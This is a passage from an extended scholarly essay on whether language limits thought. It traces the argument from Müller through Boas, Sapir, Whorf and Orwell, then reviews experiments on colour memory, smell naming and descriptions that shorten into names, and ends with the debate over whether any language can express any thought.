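This theory answers part of Rousseau's difficulty, because the diggers all make the same sound already and so don't need to agree on one. It also explains how the first words could have been general, since somebody who digs experiences many strokes as one activity. As evidence, Noiré and Müller noted that the oldest Sanskrit roots mostly mean actions that people perform together. But Sanskrit is only a few thousand years old, and people had been speaking for far longer. Müller admitted that he called its roots primitive only because philologists could not trace them further.

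Even if the theory is true, it does not support the claim that language and thought are identical. Stage 1, the consciousness of repeated acts, involves no sound, yet Müller called it "the first glimmer of conceptual thought". In the Gifford lecture he insisted that a concept and its sign arise together, but then wrote that the earliest concepts consist in people's consciousness of their own repeated acts as one action. On that account, a group that dug in silence would already have a concept.

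Müller could reply that the consciousness becomes a concept only when the sound joins it at stage 3. But at stage 4 the diggers repeat the sound to recall the digging, so they must have the digging in mind before they make the sound. Müller thus avoided the miracle by letting something very like thought come before the first word. Ebbels had proposed roughly the same thing and was willing to call it thought, but Müller could not do so under his own definition.

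## 1911 to 1956: what Boas, Sapir and Whorf claimed

Müller held that nobody can think without language, but he did not believe that some languages confine their speakers' thought more than others. The idea that they do goes back in Germany to Herder and the linguist Wilhelm von Humboldt. Three scholars of Native American languages made it a subject of research in the United States. Franz Boas, a German-born anthropologist, taught Edward Sapir, who taught Benjamin Lee Whorf. All three thought that Europeans mistook the habits of their own languages for laws of thought, but they differed on how far a language limits its speakers' thinking.

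### Boas and the words for love and pity

In Boas's time many writers believed that people whose language lacked abstract words could not think abstractly. Boas objected in the *Handbook of American Indian Languages* (1911) that the speakers might have no use for such words. He described a trial in Kwakiutl, a language of Vancouver Island whose speakers used the words for feelings only with a possessor, as in "his love for him" or "my pity for you". After some discussion, a speaker agreed that the words for love and pity made good sense by themselves, although nobody used them that way.

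Boas concluded that people would develop general terms as soon as they needed them, and he explained short lists of number words in the same way. Some languages had number words only up to two or three, and observers had inferred that their speakers could not conceive of larger numbers. Boas answered that a herder who knows every animal by name has no reason to count them. Once these peoples acquired money or other standards of value, they easily adopted words for higher numbers from other languages.

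The trial was informal, and Boas did not report how the discussion went. It counts against the vocabulary claim but not the acquisition claim, because Boas raised the idea himself and the speaker might never have reached it unaided. The speaker had never heard anyone use the Kwakiutl word for love in the new way, yet he could judge that it made sense. This weakens the possible reply that he only learned a new use for an existing word.

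### Sapir on Kant and the falling stone

Sapir (1924) took Boas's point further in an essay for the magazine *American Mercury*. He asked whether anyone could translate Kant's *Critique of Pure Reason* into "Eskimo or Hottentot", the names then usual for languages of the Arctic and southern Africa. He granted that nobody could do it at once, because the languages lacked the philosophical vocabulary. But he called them "quite hospitable" to new words. Their speakers could borrow a word, extend the meaning of an old one or build a new one from native parts. He suspected that the structure of Eskimo would express Kant's terms more easily than German did. He attributed the missing vocabulary to the speakers' culture, which he thought had not "advanced" far enough to need such ideas, but he gave no evidence about what the speakers actually thought.

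Sapir distinguished a language's vocabulary from its form, meaning its system of sounds and grammatical patterns. Speakers add to the vocabulary as their experience widens, but he thought the form was already complete and could express whatever they wanted to convey, however original. He compared two languages to two sets of axes over the same space, which give each point different coordinates but leave no point out. This view is close to Katz's later hypothesis of effability.

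Sapir's example of a difference in form is a falling stone. German speakers have to give the stone a gender. Kwakiutl speakers may wonder why English speakers do not indicate whether the speaker can see it. Nootka, also spoken on Vancouver Island, has no verb that truly corresponds to "fall", and its speakers use a single word that means roughly "it stones down". He thought all these sentences report the same physical fact, and that English speakers are wrong to suppose their own way of dividing it up is the only one.

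Sapir also warned against inferring people's concepts from their grammar. Every Nootka verb has a causative form, as "to fall" has "to fell" in English. He held that people can use such forms quickly and easily without any conscious idea of causation. If so, a distinction in a language's grammar does not by itself show that its speakers make that distinction in their thinking. Whorf was later less careful about this inference.

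Sapir (1921) had sounded less relaxed in his book *Language*, three years before the essay. He believed that people who feel they can reason without words are under an illusion, partly because they confuse thinking with having mental images. He also wrote that a new concept always first appears as a strained or extended use of old words, and becomes independent only when it gets its own word.

This is an answer to the argument from coinage, because on Sapir's account nobody has a new idea with no words attached. But someone who strains an old word is trying to give it a new meaning. So Sapir kept the no-language claim, at least for reasoning, and gave up the vocabulary claim.

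In "The Status of Linguistics as a Science" (1929), Sapir wrote that people are "very much at the mercy" of their society's language, and that they unconsciously build the "real world" largely on the language habits of their group. *The immediate sources of the 'Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis'* dates the change in his view to 1923, when he favourably reviewed *The Meaning of Meaning*, a book by C. K. Ogden and I. A. Richards on how language influences thought. The change was not abrupt, since the passage on Kant appeared a year after the review. In the same 1924 essay, Sapir praises Ogden and Richards and warns that a philosopher may become "the dupe of his speech-forms" by mistaking the rules of his grammar for features of the universe.

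Sapir's two positions are compatible. His remark about Kant was about what people can make a language express if they need to, while his 1929 claim was about what they take for granted when they are not thinking about their language. Even in 1929 he wrote only that language habits "predispose" people to certain interpretations. People can resist a predisposition, and in his 1924 essay he recommended studying very different languages as a way to do so.

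### Whorf's attack on natural logic

Whorf worked for a fire insurance company and studied linguistics with Sapir at Yale. Whorf (1940), in *Science and Linguistics*, attacked what he called natural logic, the everyday belief that people first form a thought and then find words to express it. Anyone who argues against determinism from coinage or circumlocution relies on this belief, because the argument assumes that speakers have an idea in mind before they name or describe it. Whorf found two fallacies in it:

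1. People do not notice their own grammar, because they never meet an exception to it. Whorf imagined a people who could see only blue. They would have no word for blue, and they could not formulate the rule that they saw only blue until they saw some other colour. Similarly, people who believe they are following the laws of reason may only be following the grammar of their own language.
2. People who understand each other suppose that they know how they do it. Whorf compared them to billiard players, who need not know any mechanics.

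Both points are fair, but they do not show that natural logic is wrong that thought comes before words. A billiard player who knows no mechanics still knows where he wants the ball to go, and a speaker who knows no grammar may still know what she means before she finds the words.

Whorf replaced natural logic with the claim that grammar is "the shaper of ideas". He held that people sort a flux of impressions into kinds, largely by an unspoken agreement among speakers of their language. His strongest claim, which he put in capitals, was that the terms of this agreement are "absolutely obligatory". His reason was that "we cannot talk at all" without accepting them. This reason is about talking, so it limits thought only if thinking is a kind of talking, as Müller believed. Whorf did not argue for that view here.

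Whorf's examples also show that people can see past the agreement. He argued that the difference between events and things doesn't explain why "strike" is a verb in English and "fist" is a noun, because a fist is a temporary event too. He concluded that English speakers call something an event because their grammar makes it a verb. Yet he was writing in English and expected his readers to see that a fist is temporary.

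### One noun for insects, aeroplanes and pilots

According to Whorf, the Hopi of Arizona have one noun for birds and another for everything else that flies. They call an insect, an aeroplane and an aviator by the same word, and "feel no difficulty about it". Whorf explained that the situation makes clear which one is meant.

This example counts against the vocabulary claim. Suppose Hopi speakers could think only what their words name, and that this is their only word for an insect, an aeroplane and a pilot. They could then think of a flying thing that is not a bird, but could not distinguish an insect from a pilot. Context could not show them which one a speaker meant, because a listener who sees a man climb out of an aeroplane has to tell the man from the machine before he can work that out. Müller's visitors who call every shop a "thing" raise the same problem for him.

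The example also involves coinage. Nobody had seen an aeroplane before the twentieth century, so some Hopi speaker must have been the first to apply the old word to one. That speaker had noticed a new kind of object and decided to group it with insects rather than birds.

Defenders of the sentence claim can accept all this, since the Hopi can also describe an aviator in several words. Whorf used the noun to show that languages classify things differently, and he made the same point about English. To an Eskimo, he wrote, the English word "snow" would seem almost unthinkably broad, because falling snow and slushy snow are different things to deal with. But in making this point he used circumlocution to distinguish five kinds of snow in English.

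Whorf also imagined a case in which circumlocution almost fails. A scientist whose language has words for velocity visits people who speak only of intensity, and tries to explain the velocity of a chemical reaction. He compares it to the difference between a good horse and a lazy one. They laugh, and answer that a horse moves over the ground, while the liquid in a beaker stays where it is. Whorf thought the visitor would find it "very hard" to explain himself. But he also thought both sides might realize that they were using different systems. Anyone who realized this would already have begun to think outside their own system.

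### Habitual thought

Whorf was more careful in *The Relation of Habitual Thought and Behavior to Language* (1941), which he wrote in 1939 in memory of Sapir. The paper begins with fires he had investigated for an insurance company. Workers took great care around drums of gasoline but smoked near "empty" ones, which may be more dangerous because they hold explosive vapour. Whorf thought the word "empty" misled them by suggesting that nothing was there.

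A foreman could have warned the workers in one English sentence that empty drums can explode, so the word "empty" did not limit what they could think. At most, the case shows that a word can lead people to overlook something they are able to understand. Even that is uncertain, since workers who saw no liquid in a drum might have been careless about it whatever they called it.

Whorf then turned from words to grammar, where he expected a stronger influence. English speakers say "ten days" as they say "ten men", although nobody can see ten days together. He thought this led them to imagine time as units arranged "like a row of bottles". Hopi speakers, he reported, instead say that someone left after the tenth day. He suggested that they think of a new day as the same visitor coming back. This would explain why they put so much effort into preparing for future events, since how people treat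 a visitor today can influence his later visits.

Whorf admitted that the Hopi also farmed poor soil with little rain and had to prepare carefully to survive, so their habits can be explained without grammar. He denied any general correlation between language and culture, and observed that the languages of the Hopi and the Ute, a neighbouring people, are about as similar as English and German.

The word "habitual" in Whorf's title matters for determinism because habitual thought is what people think when they do not stop to examine it, and they can think in other ways. Whorf wrote that people who inspect their own consciousness will find a single whole that keeps getting later, rather than a past, present and future. English speakers could not discover this if English tenses fixed what they could think. Whorf also believed that people perceive space in much the same way whatever language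 they speak.

Whorf went further in one sentence of the paper, where he wrote that some European ideas about time, such as the idea that two events can be simultaneous for everyone, would be very hard to express in Hopi terms, or else "impossible and devoid of meaning". Difficulty would support relativity, while impossibility would support determinism, provided that the Hopi could not change their terms. Whorf did not choose between the two.

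### What Malotki found

Whorf got most of his information from one Hopi speaker, Ernest Naquayouma, who lived in New York. The linguist Ekkehart Malotki did four years of research on the Hopi reservation and published a 600-page study, *Hopi Time*, in 1983. The first Hopi sentence in the book mentions the following day, the early morning and the hour when people pray to the sun.

Malotki found that Hopi speakers use some words for both place and time, such as *ep*, which means "there" and "then". They can describe how time feels by saying that the sun is moving slowly or quickly. During ceremonies they count days with words such as *payistala*, "the third day", literally "three-times-day". They have also kept track of days using knotted strings and notched sticks, with one knot or notch for each day. A notched stick sets days out in a row, and Whorf believed that speakers of European languages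 imagine days this way but the Hopi do not.

Malotki's analysis of tense is less secure. He took the verb ending *-ni* to mark the future. Bernard Comrie, a specialist on tense, called Malotki's case "devastating" but doubted this part of it, because *-ni* also has many uses to express wishes, commands and possibilities. If Comrie is right, Hopi may have no tenses, as Whorf thought.

Whorf's critics have sometimes overstated what he claimed. The New Republic's *Speaking Your Mind* reports that he thought Hopi "has no ways to indicate past or future". In the 1939 paper he described verb forms that distinguish what a speaker reports from what the speaker expects, and others that show which of two events came later. But in an earlier paper, published only after his death, he did write that nothing in the words or grammar of Hopi refers directly to "what we call 'time'", or to the past, present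 or future. John Lucy, who regards the argument against strong determinism as an attack on a straw man, points to the quotation marks round "time". He takes Whorf to mean that the Hopi had a different idea of time from Europeans, not that they had none.

Malotki's book removed Whorf's best-known example, and many readers took it as a refutation of linguistic relativity. But its finding that Hopi has many words for time is compatible with determinism, which predicts that people who have such words will think about time. The Hopi are therefore not an example of people whose thoughts go beyond their language. The evidence against determinism would have been stronger if Whorf had been right about the language and the Hopi had still tracked time with notched sticks.

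### How the hypothesis got its name

Sapir died in 1939 and Whorf in 1941, and neither had proposed a "Sapir-Whorf hypothesis". The linguist Harry Hoijer, another of Sapir's students, used the phrase as the title of a paper in *Language in Culture*, a conference volume he edited in 1954. In 1956 the psychologist John Carroll published Whorf's essays as *Language, Thought, and Reality*, including the earlier paper on Hopi time.

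Psychologists wanted claims they could test, and Roger Brown, who began working on the question with Eric Lenneberg in the 1950s, later set out two hypotheses he found in Whorf. The first is that speakers of languages with different structures will in general also differ in their nonlinguistic thinking. The second is that the structure of a person's native language "strongly influences or fully determines" the world view they acquire in learning it. People usually call these the weak and strong forms of the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis.

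Brown's second hypothesis combines strong determinism with a strong version of relativity. Only the phrase "fully determines" expresses determinism, so evidence of a strong influence does not confirm determinism.

### Is strong determinism a straw man?

Lucy's objection is largely right about Whorf. Someone who held the vocabulary claim would not have written the passage on the Hopi noun. Whorf also hedged many of his general statements. He wrote that people organise their impressions "largely" through the linguistic systems in their minds. He thought the experiences that English speakers class under time and matter are "not destroyed" in people whose languages class them differently. He also thought the person "most nearly free" of the bias of any one language would be a linguist who knew many very different languages.

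But Whorf also wrote in the same essay that everyone is "constrained to certain modes of interpretation even while he thinks himself most free". If this means that other interpretations are unavailable, it is a kind of determinism, though about grammar rather than vocabulary. Coining words is weak evidence against it, because people can add a noun to a language without changing how its nouns work. Whorf himself made this distinction, and believed that inventors affect a language only slowly, while the language affects them at once.

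People can explain one language's grammar in another language, which is the better evidence against a grammatical limit on thought. Whorf explained Hopi in English throughout his work on the language, as the philosopher Donald Davidson later remarked.

Other scholars came closer to the strong view. Müller and, in 1921, Sapir held the no-language claim, although neither thought that some languages made certain thoughts impossible for their speakers. The French linguist Émile Benveniste argued in 1958 that Aristotle's ten categories of being correspond to categories of Greek grammar, and concluded that what people can say limits what they can think. But he ended the same article by denying that any type of language can by itself help or hinder the mind.

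The strong view has been more common in writing about Sapir and Whorf than in their own work. A biographical note in an online edition of Sapir's *Language* credits the two men with arguing that "the limits of language restrict the scope of possible thought". In 1971 the ethnographers Robert Euler and Henry Dobyns wrote that the English concept of time was nearly incomprehensible to the Hopi. The argument against strong determinism therefore applies to claims that people have made, though mostly not to Whorf's.

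### Orwell's two proposals

The best-known expression of the vocabulary claim is in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), in which a totalitarian party is replacing English with Newspeak, a language that has fewer words every year. Syme, who works on its dictionary, promises that disloyal thoughts will become impossible because "there will be no words in which to express" them. The word "free" will survive only in sentences such as "This dog is free from lice".

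In an appendix on Newspeak, Orwell was more cautious than Syme. The party aimed to make disloyal thoughts unthinkable, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". He also conceded that a Newspeak speaker could say "Big Brother is ungood", but would lack the words to argue for it.

Circumlocution is the main difficulty for the party's plan. If the vocabulary claim were true, the party could abolish the idea of freedom by deleting that meaning of one word. But as long as people have words for wanting, going and stopping someone, a prisoner can say that he wants to go and that the guards stop him. The party therefore has to remove the words people would use to describe freedom too. Even then, the plan would succeed only if people could not notice that someone was stopping them without the words to say so.

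In "New Words", an essay he wrote in about 1940 and never published, Orwell had proposed the opposite of Newspeak. He thought English was almost useless for describing dreams and much of what goes on in a waking mind, and he wanted people to invent several thousand words for these experiences. The proposal makes sense only if people already have the experiences without words for them, as Locke supposed of the first people who named the workings of their own minds.

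Orwell did not think that one person could name such experiences alone, which he compared to playing football by oneself. People would first have to show one another the experience in a form that everybody recognised, and then agree on a name. He suggested using film, because he doubted that anyone could convey such experiences by describing them in existing words. He therefore had less faith in circumlocution than most critics of determinism do.

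## From the 1950s: how speakers express what their language has no word for

Sapir thought that speakers who lack a word can borrow one, extend the meaning of an old one or build a new one from native parts. Orwell doubted that they could describe a private experience well in words they already have. Neither tested his opinion. From the 1950s on, psychologists measured how well people describe things that have no name, while linguists and philosophers argued about whether there are thoughts that a language cannot express.

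### Six ways to fill a gap

People who coin a word rarely make up a new sound from nothing. Most of them reuse words that already exist, in one of these ways:

- *Compounding* joins two words. In 1958 the statistician John Tukey wrote *software* for computer programs, on the model of *hardware*.
- *Derivation* adds a beginning or an ending. In 1834 the philosopher William Whewell reported in the *Quarterly Review* that someone had proposed *scientist*, by analogy with *artist*.
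- *Borrowing* takes a word from another language. The Murray Islanders of the Torres Strait had no native word for blue, so they took the English one and made it *bulubulu* to match their other colour words. W. H. R. Rivers recorded this in 1901, according to Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Thought*.
- *Extension* gives an old word a new meaning. The engineers who built the first computer mouse called it a *mouse* in a report of 1965.
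- *Change of word class* turns a noun into a verb, for example. Eve and Herbert Clark, in *When Nouns Surface as Verbs* (1979), discuss a boy who "porched" a newspaper.
- *Abbreviation* shortens a longer expression. In 1948 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used *bit* for "binary digit" and credited the word to Tukey.

Whewell's story about the word *scientist* is good evidence that an idea can come before its name. Over three summers of meetings, members of the British Association for the Advancement of Science found that they had no general name for themselves. They thought *philosophers* too wide and too lofty, and *savans* both presumptuous and French. Most of them did not like *scientist* either. They could reject each name only because they already knew whom they wanted to name.

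Borrowed words are weaker evidence. Cole and Scribner infer from them that people can draw distinctions their vocabulary does not mark. But the Murray Islanders might have begun to treat blue as a separate colour only after they heard English speakers do so.

The same problem affects some famous cases of deliberate coinage. In 1942 the US Marine Corps recruited Navajo speakers to send messages in a code based on their language, which had no words for most modern weapons. The Marines' June 1945 revision of the code's dictionary has "iron fish" for a submarine, "tortoise" for a tank, "hummingbird" for a fighter plane and "potatoes" for grenades. The men who devised these terms also spoke English, so they already had a word for each weapon. They showed that Navajo speakers could quickly create terms for a new subject, but not that anybody had thought of a submarine without a word for it. Similarly,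 the Icelanders who combined their words for "number" and "prophetess" to make *tölva*, adopted for a computer in the 1960s, knew the English word.

When Michael Faraday was studying how an electric current breaks up chemical compounds, no language had a word for either of the two surfaces where the current enters and leaves the substance. He wanted names that would not commit him to a theory of what a current is, and he was not happy with the ones he had tried. In April 1834 he wrote to Whewell for help. After Faraday had explained the meaning, Whewell suggested *anode* and *cathode*, from Greek words for a way up and a way down.

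*Anode* is now part of the professional vocabulary of chemists and engineers. The linguist Geoffrey Pullum, whom Lupyan and Zettersten quote, argued that such vocabularies are unremarkable. Horse breeders have many words for horses, botanists for leaves and decorators for colours, because they need them in their work. Lupyan and Zettersten object that Pullum assumes the thought comes before the word. Their objection has some force for people learning a trade. Faraday knew what he wanted to name, but a botany student may hear the name of a leaf shape before she has noticed that leaves differ in that way.

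People can also easily describe many things their language has no word for. English has no equivalent of the Marshallese word *jatbo*, but the linguist Lynne Murphy points out in Scientific American that four words, "smell of damp clothing", express it. If English speakers often had to mention that smell, she thinks, they would shorten the phrase. In *Words for Snow Revisited*, Rea (2016) describes a comparison of many languages that supports this explanation. Languages with one word for both snow and ice tend to be spoken in warmer climates, where people have less need to tell listeners which one they mean. People in hot countries who come across ice can presumably still tell it from snow.

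### Colours that are hard to name

Speakers can use one word for two things without confusing them, as English speakers do when they call both a mother's sister and a father's sister "aunt". Yet scholars still sometimes infer what people think from how their words group things. In Scheidegger's *How Words Create Worlds* (2026), the linguist John Mansfield mentions languages of Australia and the Amazon that have one word for dogs and cats, and concludes that their speakers think of the two as one category. Cole and Scribner recommend looking instead at behaviour that does not involve words, such as whether a person can tell two colours apart.

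Brown and Lenneberg's *A study in language and cognition* (1954) was an early study of how easily speakers of a language can put something into words, which they called *codability*. They chose colour because scientists can measure it without relying on anybody's vocabulary. They showed English speakers 24 coloured chips one at a time and asked them to name each as quickly as possible. When a colour had a long name, people also took longer to start saying it and agreed less on what to call it. Brown and Lenneberg took all three as signs of low codability and used agreement as their main measure.

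They then showed other people four of the chips for a few seconds, took the chips away and asked them to find the same colours among 120. People were slightly better at finding the more codable colours. The connection was much stronger when they had to wait and do distracting tasks before they searched. It almost vanished when they saw only one chip and searched for it at once. Their success then depended on how easily the eye could distinguish the colour from the others.

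Brown and Lenneberg thought that people remember a colour partly by remembering its name, and that this helps most when the memory task is hard. If so, a good name is an advantage, but people can keep a colour in mind for a short time without one.

Lenneberg and the anthropologist John Roberts repeated the test among the Zuni of New Mexico, whose language does not distinguish yellow from orange. People who spoke only Zuni made the most mistakes in finding colours in that range, people who spoke only English made the fewest, and bilinguals came in between.

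Other results contradicted the theory. When Lenneberg used a different set of chips with more similar hues, people were *worse* at recognising the colours whose names they agreed on. Cole and Scribner's explanation is that the word "blue" helps a person find a blue chip among red and yellow ones, but not one particular blue among many. A phrase such as "the cloudy blue with a gray tinge" would be more help.

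In 1964 De Lee Lantz and Volney Stefflre tested this idea by asking one group of people to describe colour chips, at any length, so that a second group could pick them out from the descriptions. They then compared how well the second group did on each colour with how often other people recognised that colour from memory.

The table gives their correlations. A correlation of 1 would mean the two sets of scores match perfectly, and 0 would mean they have no connection.

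| Chips | What predicts memory | One chip, 5-second wait | Four chips, 5-second wait | Four chips, 30-second wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Agreement on a name | −.02 | .40 | .32 |
| Brown and Lenneberg's | Accuracy of descriptions | .51 | .86 | .78 |
| The more similar hues | Agreement on a name | −.18 | −.05 | −.30 |
| The more similar hues | Accuracy of descriptions | .32 | .71 | .66 |

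With both sets of chips, people best remembered the colours they could describe well, whether or not they agreed on a name. Lucy and Shweder (1979), in *Whorf and His Critics*, add that the correlation of .40 for naming falls to about .06 once they account for the accuracy of descriptions. Lantz and Stefflre warned that a theory limited to "dictionary words" and grammatical categories will have trouble explaining such facts, because people make up new descriptions as they need them.

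This result weakens the vocabulary claim but supports linguistic relativity quite well. Stefflre and two colleagues gave a similar test in Mexico to speakers of Spanish and of Yucatec Maya, which has few colour terms. Each group best remembered the colours that were easy to describe in its own language. These colours differed between the groups, and the two groups' memory scores were almost unrelated (a correlation of .06).

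Brown objected that how well people describe a colour may depend on the familiar objects around them as well as on their language. Correlations cannot settle this, or show whether the descriptions helped people to remember the colours or whether the colours people saw most distinctly were easier both to describe and to remember.

In 1972 Eleanor Heider reported that memory for colour depends mainly on vision. She studied the Dani of New Guinea, who have only two basic colour terms, roughly "dark" and "light". Like Americans, they remembered the best examples of red, yellow and other basic colours better than other colours. Lucy and Shweder found that these best examples were easier to spot in Heider's set of chips, even when people could look at the chip they were searching for. When they corrected this, how people described a colour predicted memory better than whether it was a best example.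 *Colour language and colour cognition* (Agrillo and Roberson, 2009) complicates both views. English speakers in its experiments described the best examples faster, more accurately and in fewer words, but did not recognise them any better when the other colours on display were arranged at random.

These studies differ on how much words help memory. None of them found that people cannot see, remember or describe a colour because it has no name.

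People can even share categories without sharing words for them. In *Categorization and naming of surface texture and color*, people who sorted samples of material by texture agreed on the groups 95% of the time. But they named the textures slowly and with difficulty, using 100 different terms, and any two of them chose the same term for only about 12% of the samples. If people had relied on names to form the groups, it would be hard to explain why those who used different names formed such similar groups.

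### Descriptions that turn into names

Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs studied sixteen students working in eight pairs. One student first described a paper figure as a person ice skating, and three rounds later called it "the ice skater". Descriptions got shorter in the same way in all eight pairs. The students giving directions used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Those 8 include words for the figure's place in the row, such as "the fourth one's". Their partners put only 2% of the figures in the wrong place.

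The listeners helped make the names. When one student said "the rabbit", his partner hesitated, so he added that it was asleep, with its ears and head pointing down. Listeners asked for more description on 36% of the figures in the first round and on only 3% in the last. Robert Krauss and Sidney Weinheimer had found in the 1960s that speakers shortened their descriptions only if their listeners could respond. In one of their examples, "the one that looks like an upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" became "martini".

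Hawkins, Frank and Goodman (2019), in *Characterizing the dynamics of learning in repeated reference games*, repeated the experiment online with 83 pairs, who typed instead of speaking. The descriptions again got shorter. They shortened less after the listener had picked the wrong figure, which suggests that speakers were adjusting to what their partner had understood. Speakers dropped whole phrases at a time until a short label remained, often an adjective and a noun. Pairs were most likely to keep words they had at first used for only one of the twelve figures. Different pairs ended up with very different names for the same figure.

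This corpus also shows how well circumlocution works between strangers. In the first round, before a pair had any names for the figures, listeners picked the right one 78% of the time, according to *A Dynamic-Semantics Framework for Grounding Human Referring Expressions in Visual Perceptual Data* (2026), which reuses the data. Random guessing among the twelve figures would be right about 8% of the time.

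Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025), in *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, ruled out tiredness and boredom as the main reason people use fewer words as a game goes on. They had 151 pairs play with ten figures, five of which came up in every round and five only once. Pairs came to use far fewer words for the repeated figures, but descriptions of the others did not shrink nearly as much, even late in the game.

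Ji and colleagues also tested whether a new name such as "the ice skater" works like a proper name, which belongs to one thing only, or like an ordinary noun, which can apply to new cases. Each player described twenty other figures alone, before and after the game. Some of these looked like figures in the game, but the partners never discussed them. After the game the partners' descriptions were slightly more alike than before, and most alike for figures that closely resembled the ones they had discussed. There was some evidence, though less certain, that the change was larger when the pair had discussed the similar figure repeatedly. So the new names seem to have been something like ordinary nouns. Perhaps they changed how the players saw the other figures, or perhaps each player had just picked up the other's way of talking.

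Describing a thing successfully does not always lead to a name for it. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compares 42 pairs of people with language models that can process images, all playing a game of this kind. The models succeed without forming the shared names that human partners settle on.

These games are some evidence against determinism, because the speakers certainly had something in mind that no English word named. One of the students whom Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs recorded first said "the guy", then "the person", and started to describe the figure's legs before he settled on one leg, kicked up to the left. He corrected himself because his words did not fit the figure. But the figure was on the table in front of him, so Müller would have said that he was comparing his words with something he saw, not with a thought. Faraday's letter avoids this objection, because he could not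 see an electric current enter or leave anything and had to reason that it did.

### Whether any language can express any thought

Lenneberg and Roberts (1955), in *The Language of Experience*, sorted earlier writers into two camps. Some saw a language as a direct expression of its speakers' view of the world and tended to deny that it could be translated, while others saw language as an arbitrary outer form for thought and believed perfect translation was possible. Lenneberg and Roberts thought that anybody who had learned two languages as a child would reject both views, knowing that much can be translated, though not word for word, and that some kinds of thinking seem to be affected by one of the languages and not by the other.

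In 1954 the linguist Charles Hockett took a middle position. He thought that languages differ less in what people can say in them than in what they can say easily. This fits the evidence on colour well. On his view, speakers whose language has no word for an idea can still express it, but with more effort.

In his 1959 essay on translation, Jakobson made the stronger claim that people can convey any experience in any existing language, and that languages differ in what they *must* convey. He listed Sapir's ways of filling a gap, along with circumlocution. His examples came from Chukchi, a language of the far northeast of Siberia that had only recently acquired a written form. Its speakers called chalk "writing soap", a screw a "rotating nail" and a watch a "hammering heart".

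Roman Jakobson thought that gaps in grammar, like gaps in vocabulary, were no obstacle to translation. Some languages have one form for two of a thing and another for three or more. The English sentence "She has brothers" does not show which form is right, but a translator can write "She has either two or more than two brothers", which is clumsy but means the same.

Katz's principle of effability is much the same claim. On this view, translation fails because a language lacks words, and speakers can make up for that lack. Murphy takes the same view of *jatbo* when she says that "any language should be able to talk about anything".

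In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), Davidson remarked that Whorf had explained Hopi in English. He also asked what could count as evidence that a language is untranslatable. Suppose explorers meet a people whose speech nobody can translate at all. To be sure that these people are speaking, the explorers need some idea of what the people believe and mean by their sounds. But anyone who has worked that out has begun to translate. So nobody could have good evidence both that these people have a language and that it is wholly untranslatable.

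Davidson also considered partial failures of translation. If a friend watches a ketch sail past and admires the "yawl", he may have mistaken one kind of boat for the other, or he may use the word differently. Listeners have to work out what he believes and what his words mean at the same time, and they can do so only by assuming that he agrees with them about most things. Davidson concluded that it is never clear that a difference lies in people's concepts rather than in their opinions.

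This is a strong reply to anyone who claims to *know* of a thought that English speakers cannot have. It does not prove that no such thought exists, since there might be one that nobody could identify. Whorf could also have answered that describing a way of thinking is different from thinking that way. A doctor can explain colour-blindness in detail without seeing colours as a colour-blind patient does.

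### What a paraphrase leaves out

Jakobson made an exception for poetry, where grammar carries part of the meaning. He recalled that the Russian painter Ilya Repin was puzzled to find German artists depicting Sin as a woman. The word for sin is feminine in German but masculine in Russian. An English speaker can fully understand this explanation, but the English word "sin" still will not suggest a woman.

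Ordinary sentences raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. "Anna is late again" presupposes that she has been late before. "Anna is late, and she has been late before" describes the same situation but presents her earlier lateness as new information. A listener who answers the first sentence with "No, she isn't" denies only that she is late now.

The linguists Kai von Fintel and Lisa Matthewson discuss this kind of doubt about effability in their survey *Universals in Semantics* (2008). A translation can be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original and still differ in what it presupposes or suggests. Effability remains plausible if a thought consists only of what would make a sentence true, but exact translation may often be impossible if a thought includes everything a speaker gets across. Examples alone won't settle whether effability holds, because the answer depends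 partly on how "thought" is defined.

Smells are a harder test, because English speakers have trouble describing even the familiar ones. In *Odors Are Expressible in Language, as Long as You Speak the Right Language* (2014), Asifa Majid and Niclas Burenhult asked ten speakers of English and ten speakers of Jahai, a language of hunter-gatherers in the Malay Peninsula, to name 80 colours and 12 smells, including lemon, petrol, soap and onion. The English speakers agreed far more about the colours than about the smells, while the Jahai speakers named both about equally consistently. One English speaker who smelled cinnamon rambled for several sentences, complained that he couldn't get the word, and settled on the brand name of a cinnamon chewing gum.

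Jahai has about a dozen verbs for kinds of smell. One of them applies to petrol, smoke and bat droppings. English speakers usually name the source instead, as in "it smells like lemon".

The list "petrol, smoke and bat droppings" is not a very good circumlocution for the Jahai verb. A Jahai speaker can say whether the verb applies to an unfamiliar smell, but an English reader who knows only the list has to guess what the three smells have in common. A few hours with a Jahai teacher and some samples would probably teach the word better than any English description. Pruss's distinction is useful here, since people would be learning the word partly by smelling things and not from a definition.

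Lacking such verbs does not seem to make English speakers smell things very differently. In 2018 Majid, Burenhult and colleagues gave the same smells to 30 Jahai and 30 Dutch speakers and recorded their faces. The Dutch speakers named sources and the Jahai speakers used their general smell verbs, but the two groups' first facial reactions were alike. These reactions show only whether somebody likes a smell, so they leave open whether a Dutch speaker notices what petrol and bat droppings have in common.

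### Why the sentence claim survives

The vocabulary claim is wrong if people can remember colours they have no agreed name for and describe unnamed shapes well enough for a stranger to find them. A defender might reply that every word in "a person who's ice skating" names something, so the student was thinking only of things that English has words for. But on that view people can think of any combination of named things, even a new one. The defender has then replaced the vocabulary claim with one very close to the sentence claim.

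The experiments cannot refute the sentence claim, because they counted a description as a success when somebody else could pick out the right thing from the words. In every success, therefore, an English sentence expressed what the speaker had in mind, as far as the task required. Effability cannot refute the claim either. If Jakobson and Katz were right, a sentence can express any thought, so no thought could be a counterexample. That would not show that language sets the limit on thought, since people may have extended their languages to fit their thoughts, as the Chukchi did with "writing soap".

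Failed descriptions are not conclusive counterexamples to determinism, though they look more promising. The man with the cinnamon knew the smell but did not capture it in his sentences, which shows only that he did not find the right sentence in the time he had. A determinist can also reply that a smell is a sensation, not a thought.

Colour memory comes closer to refuting the sentence claim. A person who has seen one chip and can then find it among 120 remembers its colour more precisely than most people could describe it. The person could still point and say "It was that one". If sentences that depend on pointing count, English can express anything that a person can point to, and the sentence claim has very little content. If they do not count, many people recognise colours that they could not put into words. Whether this refutes the claim then depends on whether recognising a colour is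 a kind of thinking, which Müller denied and Galton would probably have accepted.

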